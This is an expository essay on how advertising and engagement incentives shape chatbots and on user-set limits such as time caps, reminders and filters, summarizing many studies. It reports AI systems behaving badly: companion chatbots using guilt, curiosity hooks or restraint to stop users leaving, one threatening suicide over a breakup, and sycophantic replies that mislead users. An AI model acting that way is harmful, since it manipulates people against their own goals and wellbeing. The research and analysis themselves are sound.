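Advertising can make extra use profitable. If an hour of chat costs the operator 20 cents and brings in 30 cents from advertisers, the operator gains 10 cents from every additional hour. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT's free tier. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so this was roughly a dollar per user per year, although many of them did not see ads.

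In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, Goutbeek (2026) argues that advertising will push chatbots in the same direction as social media. Platforms funded by advertising need attention and personal data. A chatbot that seems human and agrees with its users gets more of both, because people talk to it for longer and tell it more about themselves. Facebook could make its service worse and still keep users because leaving meant losing touch with friends. Chatbots have no network of friends to keep people from leaving, so Goutbeek expects companies to rely on emotional attachment instead.

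One of Goutbeek's examples is the first attempt to replace GPT-4o, when so many attached users protested that OpenAI brought the model back within days. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had decided to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite renewed protests. By then, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and with so few users left, their strong attachment did not stop the company from withdrawing the model.

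Goutbeek also says that the average user of Character.AI, a companion app, spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, nearly eight times as long as the average ChatGPT session. This comparison overstates the difference because it compares a whole day with a single session.

OpenAI replies that ads are clearly labeled and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company also has guardrails to keep ads out of conversations in which users are emotionally vulnerable. Goutbeek doubts that such promises will last, since Facebook's early promises about users' control over their data did not. Even if they do last, they don't address the incentive to prolong conversations, because a company can keep ads separate from answers and still earn more when people talk for longer. The guardrails help somewhat by removing direct ad income from emotional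 conversations, but those conversations may still lead people to come back for others that carry ads.

Advertising may give chatbots less reason to maximize engagement than it gives social media. Social media advertisers largely pay for attention, while many of ChatGPT's advertisers want to reach people who are about to buy something and judge the ads by the cost of winning a customer. WeightWatchers, for example, reportedly paid 15.3 percent less per customer through ChatGPT than through its usual search ads. A short conversation about which running shoes to buy may therefore be worth more than three hours of companionship. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, businesses and developers, so advertising is only one of several influences.

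The timing also counts against treating advertising as the main cause, because the GPT-4o episode took place months before ChatGPT carried any ads. A company that wants to grow has reasons to value return visits whatever it sells. The case for blaming advertising is still an inference from the history of social media and from plausible incentives, since no published test compares the same chatbot with and without advertising revenue.

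### What a chatbot can do that a feed cannot

A social media feed can only rank posts and videos that other people have already made for a wide audience, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person, using what that person has just said and sometimes what it has stored from earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Meta's characters can also generate pictures unprompted to enrich a conversation. Breadth of engagement rose by another 2.1 percent in the version where this was the main new feature, though other improvements also contributed.

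A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by offering to do more. In the chat histories that Hiniker and colleagues studied, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often praised a request, answered it, and then made such an offer. This resembles autoplay on a video site, except that the offer follows from the user's own question. Such offers are often useful. Han and colleagues found that some kinds of training make follow-up questions less common.

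The published methods do not yet produce long-term planning. Meta's training scored one reply at a time, given the conversation up to that point. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer conversations improve.

For commitment devices, the most important difference between chatbots and feeds is that a chatbot can respond to a person's reasons for stopping. A feed can show a better video to someone who is about to leave, but it cannot argue that they have time for it. Goutbeek cites experiments in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences by two or three points and weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. Those experiments did not test whether AI can persuade someone to keep chatting, which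 may be easier or harder. Hiniker and colleagues document such attempts. In one, a user worried about getting into trouble over a nine o'clock curfew, and the romantic companion answered that "just a few more minutes won't hurt".

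## What happens when a user tries to limit a chatbot

No published trial seems to have tested time limits or delays that people set on their own chatbot use, so researchers don't yet know whether a tool like Phone Dashboard would work as well on ChatGPT or a companion chatbot as it did on apps like Instagram. Chai found that slower replies made conversations slightly shorter, but the company imposed those delays, rather than users choosing them. Researchers know more about the situations a limit would have to handle, such as what companion chatbots write when someone wants to leave. Nearly all of that evidence comes from chatbots rather than social media.

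One user-controlled tool that warns people rather than limiting them has been tested in a small field study. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. After each reply, a language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, checks the exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and claims to human feelings, and a small flag appears under the reply if it finds one. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change their behavior. Similarly, in the Danish trial of one sec, asking teenagers to reflect had far less effect than making them wait. A chatbot tool that made people wait might therefore work better than a warning, but this would need testing.

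### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

Many people say goodbye before closing a chatbot, which gives it a chance to reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports a series of studies of these goodbyes. In the first, nearly a quarter of the users of three companion apps sent a farewell message before leaving. Users were more likely to do so after a longer conversation.

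The researchers then audited six companion apps. They used a language model to simulate a user who exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to the goodbyes from each app and classified them by hand. The replies were manipulative 59 percent of the time on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. None were manipulative on Flourish, an app for mental health and wellness, so a companion app can evidently operate without such replies.

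The average for the five apps other than Flourish is 37 percent. An earlier version of the research reported 43 percent, which matches the average without Chai, so the difference probably reflects which apps the researchers counted.

The audit does not explain what causes these replies. They could come from an operator's written instructions or from training on engagement. Chai trained reward models to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of such replies among the five.

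The manipulative replies fell into six types. The researchers tested five of these types on American adults. In one experiment they measured how long people stayed, and in another they asked people whether they would want to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
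| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | – | 16 seconds | 46 |

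The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies combined two types.

The times come from 1,161 people who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie. The researchers then had them send a goodbye and randomly assigned Jessie's reply. Participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a neutral one. The hint, in which Jessie mentioned wanting "to say one more thing", worked best. People sent an average of 3.6 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The researchers' claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times comes from this increase, which is more than 14 times the neutral average. People also stayed about 80 seconds longer.

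Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint. Anger led people to write more, for instance to correct the chatbot, but did not keep them there longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43 percent answered politely, as they might with a person, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

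Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared five-minute and 15-minute conversations. The hint worked equally well after both, so keeping chats short would not by itself make leaving easier. But neither length is much evidence about a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year, where guilt may matter more.

Noticing the manipulation offers some protection. De Freitas reports that when people perceived manipulative intent, curiosity did less to keep them in the conversation. But De Freitas also told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In the experiment on whether people would want to stop using the app, 1,137 people read one short exchange, and they rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Replies that described hurt or restraint made them want to stop more,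 but the hint did not. An operator that cared about both engagement and lost customers would therefore prefer the hint.

These results affect how a limit should end a conversation. If the phone closes the app at eleven without warning, the user doesn't say goodbye, so the chatbot has no goodbye to answer. A warning five minutes earlier, like the one in Phone Dashboard, lets people finish what they are doing, but it also prompts them to say goodbye. If the limit is soft, the chatbot's reply may arrive just as the user is deciding whether to add time.

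The experiments cannot show how often such a reply would get users to break a limit they had set themselves. The researchers decided when participants said goodbye, so participants had no plan of their own to keep. An extra 80 seconds is also trivial unless it restarts the conversation.

### What a cap on minutes leaves untouched

A daily cap makes the most sense if harm grows with time spent. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can become attached to a chatbot in very little time. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults had one five-to-ten-minute conversation with a language model every weekday, which is less time than many people would allow themselves under a voluntary limit.

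Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the model. They made some versions warmer by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and others more formal by subtracting it. The warm versions' replies included jokes, simulated emotion and claims to have experiences.

The researchers wanted to know whether people would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as some smokers crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also reported more sadness each week when their conversations ended, and their sadness increased slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

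People who had talked to a warm version also became about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship than people who had talked to a formal one. In a separate study of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, its tone made no detectable difference a month later.

For most participants, liking and wanting the chatbot rose or fell together, but 23 percent came to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a formal one produces one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people. When the conversations are also about emotional topics rather than politics, the estimate is one for every 11.

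At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. People were twice as likely to do this after a month as after a single conversation. Politeness alone would not explain that difference, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

A ten-minute cap would not have prevented any of this. Longer conversations might have produced stronger attachment, but the trial did not test them.

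Whether the attachment did any harm is less clear. The warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics, but no worse than those who had only one conversation. The main drawback may be that people keep wanting, and making time for, something that brings them no lasting benefit.

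Moderately warm models were more popular than very warm ones and produced the most engagement and attachment. On the researchers' scale, the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version with the largest effects. An operator that followed users' preferences would therefore move toward greater engagement and attachment.

### Minutes and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial with 981 participants. The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but let them decide how much longer to talk. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

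People who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less socially active, and they reported more problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. However, the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so something else may have caused both the longer use and the loneliness. A person who loses a friend in the second week, for example, may talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier because of that loss. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that a cap would make anyone less lonely.

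A typical cap of 30 minutes a day would also have left almost everyone's use unchanged, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The loose TikTok limits that people chose in the experiment by Silverman and colleagues had similarly little effect.

The kind of conversation mattered as well as its length. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for people who used text. Yet for the same amount of time, both voice groups were less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. This advantage disappeared with heavier use, and the comparison is imperfect because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, a limit that counts every minute equally could miss the conversations that matter most.

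Short daily conversations may also change where people turn for help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports on a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design, finds that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it.

### The effect of a single conversation

Sycophancy can affect people's judgment before any reasonable limit would apply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The models also sided with the poster, on average, in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community thought the poster had behaved badly.

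The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to affirm the user's actions, and the other was not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

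The effects were larger in the two experiments where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. The sycophantic reply made them feel 43 to 62 percent more in the right and 21 to 28 percent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot rarely brought up the other person's point of view, according to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. A time limit could reduce the number of such conversations, but it cannot supply the missing point of view, and the first conversation of the day would still have its effect.

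Cheng and colleagues measured people's judgments and intentions immediately afterwards, so the effects may fade. They also did not ask about chatbot use itself. But someone who asks a chatbot whether they talk to it too much is also asking it to judge their behavior, and a sycophantic answer could persuade them that they don't need a limit.

### Who finds it hard to stop

Many people stop using a companion chatbot without difficulty. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 in the word game group. The games may have been more fun, and people who are assigned a companion may not want one. Still, three weeks of daily chatbot use did not create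 a strong habit in most participants.

About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their AI companion, according to earlier research by De Freitas cited in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in such relationships between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide.

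The researchers recruited participants through online communities and public posts, so the 16 interviews cannot show how common such messages are. They do show a pressure that the phone studies did not involve. A user who blocks the companion app may still feel responsible for the companion.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports of harm, about half from users and half from other people who knew about the case. It counts use as compulsive if someone has lost some control over it and either puts it before other activities or continues despite recognizing the harm. It counts use as intensive if it fills most waking hours or involves repeated sessions that last at least eight hours or through the night.

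Users described compulsive use in 21 percent of their reports and intensive use in 15 percent. In reports from other people, the figures were 4 percent and 31 percent. This may be because outsiders can see the hours more easily than the loss of control. A screen-time log would also show hours more easily than loss of control. Because people submitted these reports after something had gone wrong, the percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general.

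Stored memory could also discourage users from leaving a chatbot, since they may have to explain their job, family and unfinished projects again to a new one. There is less evidence that memory deepens attachment. When Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations, participants noticed the difference, but memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. However, a month of short conversations creates far less history than someone would lose by leaving an AI companion after several years.

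### Break reminders

ChatGPT and Character.AI both have reminders run by the companies that operate them. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. During a long session, users see a message suggesting a break, but they can keep chatting. Character.AI notifies users after an hour-long session and displays notices that its characters are not real people.

Neither company seems to have published figures on whether these reminders reduce use. Evidence from phones is mixed. Danish teenagers often stopped when a reminder told them their planned time was up, but TikTok's prompts after an hour hardly reduced use. ChatGPT's reminder is closer to TikTok's, because the operator decides when it appears and the user can easily dismiss it.

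A reminder after an hour would also come too late to influence many of the effects the chatbot studies found. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would never have seen one, nor would people in the eight-turn conversations about personal conflicts.

Many proposed laws would require reminders that a chatbot is not human. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Karpas that such reminders are based on a misunderstanding of how people use chatbots. Nearly all users know they are talking to AI, but they respond socially anyway. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this view. Sycophancy had a similar effect on people whether they were told a reply came from an AI system or from a person.

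Luria's point may not hold for the most vulnerable users. In the reports of harm, 31 percent of cases involved a belief that AI is conscious. Kirk and colleagues also found that a month with a warm model increased people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. Some people may therefore need the reminder, though a standard notice may not convince someone who already believes their companion has feelings.

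Reminding lonely users that a chatbot is software could harm them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the chatbot does not explain all of the improvement. Someone who turns to a companion because they have nobody else to talk to probably knows it is software. Telling them so in the middle of a painful conversation could take away some of the comfort without giving them a person to talk to.

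This is still mostly an argument, but one result from Kirk and colleagues suggests that tone matters when a conversation ends. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the model, 15.8 percent of those with the most formal version felt worse afterwards, compared with between 2 and 3.5 percent for the other versions. A reminder about the time, or about a plan the user has made, would avoid telling lonely people what they already know.

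### One limit for several kinds of use

A hard limit would very probably reduce time on the chatbot it blocks, so it would pass the first test, at least for that app. Total chatbot use might fall much less, because other chatbots are easy to open and Phone Dashboard participants readily moved to other apps. Someone attached to a particular companion may not accept a replacement, but a person who mainly wants to talk could easily switch. Blocking every chatbot is also awkward because Meta's AI characters are inside WhatsApp, where people talk to their friends.

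The second test, whether use comes closer to what the user wants, is harder to pass because people use the same chatbot for different purposes. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Most of them had used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) notes that people often combine several kinds of chatbot use, so sorting them by a single main purpose is misleading.

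Time limits apply to every use of a chatbot, including those the user wants to keep. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT for 40 minutes of work during the day and 20 minutes of conversation at night, and wants to give up the conversation. A 40-minute daily cap would achieve this on an ordinary day. But if work takes only 20 minutes, the cap leaves 20 minutes for conversation, and if work takes 60 minutes, the cap blocks the last 20 minutes of it. Blocking the app after ten at night would fit this user's goal better, unless they also work late.

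On the third test, a time limit doesn't control what the chatbot writes before time runs out, which could include reasons to remove the limit. Few Phone Dashboard participants permanently switched off their limits, but none of the apps they limited could generate arguments for doing so. A waiting period before users could loosen or remove a chatbot limit, like those in Phone Dashboard and the Finnish gambling trial, would at least prevent one persuasive conversation from undoing the limit immediately.

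## AI tools that work for the user

The time limits and delays in the earlier experiments followed fixed rules, while an operator can keep adjusting a chatbot until people stay longer. AI could make the user's tools adaptive too. A model could decide when to interrupt, a filter could change what the service shows, or the chatbot could follow an instruction the user gave earlier. Researchers have tested interruptions on phones and filters on social media feeds. They have studied instructions and goal setting with chatbots, but that evidence concerns flattery and personal goals rather than time spent chatting.

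### Choosing when to interrupt and what to write

*Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Xiao et al., 2024) tested an Android app that predicts phone overuse. For two weeks, the app repeatedly asked people whether they were overusing their phones, and a model learned to predict their answers from signals such as app use, movement, location and time of day. After that, the model made a prediction whenever someone opened an app they had chosen to restrict, and every five minutes while they used it. If it predicted overuse, the person had to either type 12 random digits or leave the app. People could also mark whether they agreed that they shouldn't be using the app. Each night, the system retrained each person's model on these answers, giving recent days more weight.

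Seventy-one people aged 18 to 27, all with high scores for smartphone addiction, completed the eight-week study. In the last four weeks, the app switched daily among four versions. The table compares use of the restricted apps with use during a week without interruptions, when people averaged 214 minutes a day.

| How the app timed interruptions | App visits | Time on apps |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −7.0% | −6.7% |
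| With a model that stayed the same | −7.8% | −6.9% |
| With a model updated nightly | −10.2% | −10.1% |
| With the updated model, plus a short explanation | −8.3% | −8.3% |

The updated models interrupted people less often than random timing did. People agreed with a 56 percent higher share of the interruptions and left the app after a 29 percent higher share. But the differences in time spent using the app were not statistically significant, even compared with the week without interruptions. The best version reduced app use by only about 7 minutes a day more than random timing did.

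A high acceptance rate can be misleading because people may accept an interruption when they were about to leave anyway. Suppose 60 percent of people who run out of new posts would leave unprompted, and 65 percent would leave if interrupted. In the middle of an absorbing video, those figures are 10 and 30 percent. Interrupting the video has a lower acceptance rate, but it changes 20 decisions in 100 instead of 5. A model that learns from users' agreement could therefore come to favor the moments when interrupting makes the least difference.

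*MindShift* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write the messages that interrupted people's phone use. When someone opened a restricted app, MindShift asked whether they had opened it out of habit, for a specific purpose or to relax. People who chose habit then reported whether they felt bored or stressed and whether they had something else to do. GPT-3.5 used these answers, along with the time, location, recent phone use and the person's goals, to write a short message, such as one encouraging a stressed student to finish an article. The person could quit or continue, and up to three more messages followed at two-minute intervals.

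Twenty-five young adults completed the five-week trial. In the first week, the app only asked about their purpose. They then spent two weeks with MindShift and two weeks with a simpler version whose messages ignored mood and goals, in varying order. People quit in 45.1 percent of habitual sessions with MindShift, 38.5 percent with the simpler version and 12.7 percent when they saw only the question. MindShift's advantage over the simpler version was not statistically significant for whole sessions, but its individual messages worked significantly more often.

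Daily use of the restricted apps fell from 1.23 hours in the first week, when people were only asked why they were opening an app, to 1.11 hours with MindShift. This drop of about 7 minutes was only marginally significant. Scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire fell from 47.5 to 35.2, a drop of 26 percent (the paper incorrectly states 34.7 percent). Because the question-only week always came first, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. People could also avoid MindShift's messages by giving a different reason for opening an app, and they described only 14 percent of openings as habitual.

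In the Danish trial, a six-second wait reduced teenagers' social media use by 36 percent without using an AI model. The studies' participants and designs differ too much to rank the interventions, but so far there is little reason to think that a well-timed or well-worded message works better than a plain delay.

More precise triggers might help. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) proposes interrupting people only when they want to stop but can't, and more forcefully the larger the gap between their wish to stop and their ability to do so. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) explores using phone and wearable data to predict which social media sessions people will regret, but no one has tested whether bodily signals could trigger a useful interruption before such a session.

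Asking chatbot users about their purpose could distinguish work from conversations they want to give up. However, MindShift asked only when someone opened an app, so the same approach could miss a chat that begins with a work question and turns into something else.

### Filtering what the user sees

Unlike a timer, a filter can address influence within the conversation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) showed that researchers can reorder a feed without the platform's help. A browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed on X and sent the posts to a server, where one model picked out political posts and a language model checked each for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The server moved posts with at least four signs further down and returned the feed to the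 browser. This added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed.

In the summer of 2024, 727 American X users completed a ten-day experiment in which a random half had such posts moved down in their feeds for the last seven days. That half saw 91 percent fewer of these posts than the control group, and their feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent on X. Piccardi and colleagues published the study in *Science* in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people whose feeds had fewer of these posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes.

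A larger experiment suggests that filters of this kind don't reliably reduce use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 desktop users over six months. On average, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Polarization fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations, and well-being did not change. None of the methods aimed to reduce use, and the researchers chose the goals, so the experiment does not show what a filter could do for someone who wants to spend less time on a feed.

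An extension can also delete posts or rewrite their text, for instance to soften an aggressive tone, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues explain in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024). This is the closest precedent for filtering a chatbot's replies. If a user said goodbye and a companion chatbot hinted at something they would miss, the filter could shorten the reply to "Goodbye". It could also remove flattery or offers to do more at the end of an answer. The extension that Elangovan and colleagues tested already used a second model to check each chatbot reply, but it only flagged problems.

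Feed filters can reorder dozens of posts, but a chatbot usually sends one reply. A chatbot filter could request four replies and show the one that best fits the user's goal. Chai uses the same method to increase engagement. But this would roughly quadruple the operator's computing costs per message, and the operator could refuse.

Checking replies for accuracy would not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that can only tell the truth but chooses which truths to mention. At each step, it has several true facts and picks

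argmax P(what the user already believes | fact)

The AI system mentions whichever fact most strengthens the user's current belief. In simulations, even true facts chosen this way could make a trusting user increasingly confident in something false. For example, someone who wonders whether late chats affect their sleep might read that they got up on time on Monday, but not that they overslept on Tuesday and Wednesday. To correct this, a filter would have to know the missing facts and add them.

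### Asking the chatbot to keep a rule

Many chatbots let users save instructions, such as "end the conversation after 30 minutes", for later conversations. With each message, the model would receive this rule alongside the conversation, judge whether the time was up and, if so, write a goodbye instead of an answer. A language model has no clock, so the operator would have to supply the time.

A goodbye also doesn't close the app. The chatbot will normally answer if the user sends another message, so the rule is a soft limit, and its strength depends on how the model responds to objections. A model that always follows the latest request would drop the rule when the user needs it, while one that always follows the earlier instruction would cut off someone with a real deadline. The outcome depends partly on the developer's published rules for model behavior. Training on users' approval probably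 makes the model more likely to give in, because someone who wants to keep talking is unlikely to reward a refusal.

A good test would give models such a rule, have users give increasingly persuasive reasons to break it, and count how often the models kept it. It would also need legitimate exceptions, since otherwise a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Users' experience with flattery offers some indirect evidence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8 percent of the discussions it analyzed among ChatGPT users concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Some users asked neutral questions or wrote in a colder tone, and one reported that ChatGPT now pushed back. When these methods failed, some people ignored the flattering passages and others looked for a different chatbot. These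 are users' own impressions, and a model can follow an instruction about tone without ever refusing to continue the conversation.

Chatbots may help people more with writing a rule than with keeping it. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people to set a personal goal with one of five chatbots. The simplest chatbot asked two fixed questions. The other four guided people step by step, and three of those used a language model to add suggestions, feedback or both.

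Guidance and feedback improved people's goals and their if-then plans, such as "If it is ten o'clock, I will leave my phone in the kitchen". But they did not make people more committed to their goals or more determined to carry out their plans. Suggestions had no effect on the main measures of goal quality.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, also measured later progress toward the goals. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or without help. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress at an average of 3.45 out of 7 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 without help. Only the difference between the coach and no help was significant, and commitment again did not differ significantly.

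People felt more accountable to the coach than to the questionnaire, and the researchers' analysis suggests this feeling helped them make progress. Feeling accountable could also make a chatbot harder to leave. Some users of companion chatbots already feel responsible for their companions.

A chatbot could help someone choose a clearer limit than the loose ones many people picked on TikTok. But a few written questions, like those in the Phone Dashboard surveys, might work nearly as well.

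### Access, privacy and competing interests

The feed filters worked only in desktop browsers. When Piccardi and colleagues recruited through one survey company, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others used phones or unsupported browsers. Stray and colleagues could not change feeds in mobile apps either.

On Android phones, Time2Stop and MindShift could detect which app was open and display a message on top of it. That is enough to interrupt a chat, but rewriting a reply inside another company's app is much harder. An operator can also break a browser extension, deliberately or not, by changing its own website.

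A filter needs to read the conversation, which may contain things the user has told nobody else. MindShift sent information about people's behavior and moods to OpenAI. Wu and colleagues left out identifying details but acknowledge that some privacy risk remains. They suggest that future systems use open models that researchers can run themselves. Running a model on the user's device would protect privacy better but limit the model's size.

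Someone also has to pay for a second model that reads every reply. If the developer charges a subscription, it earns more from people who keep needing help than from those who learn to manage alone. If it advertises how many interruptions people accept, it has a reason to interrupt people who were about to leave anyway. The chatbot's operator could offer the same help cheaply and with full access to the conversation, but it would have the same conflict of interest that TikTok had with its 60-minute limit.

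The operator also has far more data than a tool that works for the user. Chai trained its reward models on 50 million partial conversations, whereas Time2Stop collected about 115,000 answers from its participants and had to adapt to each person's habits. The user's tool may have information the operator lacks, such as the user's goal and what they do in other apps. But its data on the user's behavior may become outdated when the operator changes the chatbot.

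### Enforcing a simple rule

These disadvantages matter most if the helper has to persuade the user to leave. Enforcing a simple rule is easier. A program that blocks chatbots at 10 p.m. needs only a clock and a list of apps and websites, not access to the conversation. It costs almost nothing to run, and a chatbot's messages can't change the time.

AI could still help by telling work apart from unwanted conversation, which a time limit cannot do. Suppose a user spends 40 minutes on work and 20 minutes on a conversation they want to give up. A model that classified each minute correctly 90 percent of the time would, on average, block 4 minutes of work and allow 2 minutes of the unwanted conversation. That could be better than a fixed cap when the amount of work varies from day to day, but the model would have to read the chat. The operator could also make classification harder by having the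 chatbot add personal questions to its answers about work.

Letting an AI helper grant exceptions is riskier. If the user can ask the helper for another half hour, they can repeat whatever reason the chatbot has just given them for staying. A rule that users can change only from the next day, as in Phone Dashboard, prevents this. But it rules out legitimate exceptions, such as when the user has a deadline that evening.

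## Changing what the chatbot is rewarded for

A chatbot's operator could stop rewarding it for keeping users talking, rather than leaving users to resist it. This would also help people who never install a tool, and unlike a timer, it could change what the chatbot writes. But the operator would need a better objective than engagement, and users would have to trust its claim that it had made the change. Researchers have tested other objectives mainly on social media. For chatbots, most of the evidence comes from rules that developers have published and tests they have run on their own models.

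### When more use means less value

Even an operator that wanted to please its users could harm them by maximizing engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such an operator to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather have it moved out of reach.

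In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The researchers had posts and videos in mind, but the reasoning also fits a chatbot's replies. After each reply, the reflective side still wants another with probability q. As long as it does, a reply is worth v on average. Every reply also takes time, worth W, that the person could have spent on something else.

Once the reflective side has had enough, further replies are worth nothing, but the person may not stop immediately. Each reply has a probability p of drawing them into the next one before they think about leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The average number of replies, T, and their average net value to the person, S, are

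T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the replies the person wanted and the second covers the ones that came afterwards. The operator can observe T but not S.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when a developer changes the chatbot in different ways.

| Version of the chatbot | p | q | Replies | Net value to the user |
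|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to leave | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to leave | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third versions both make conversations 40 percent longer. An operator that measures only length can't tell that one is better for the user than the original and the other much worse.

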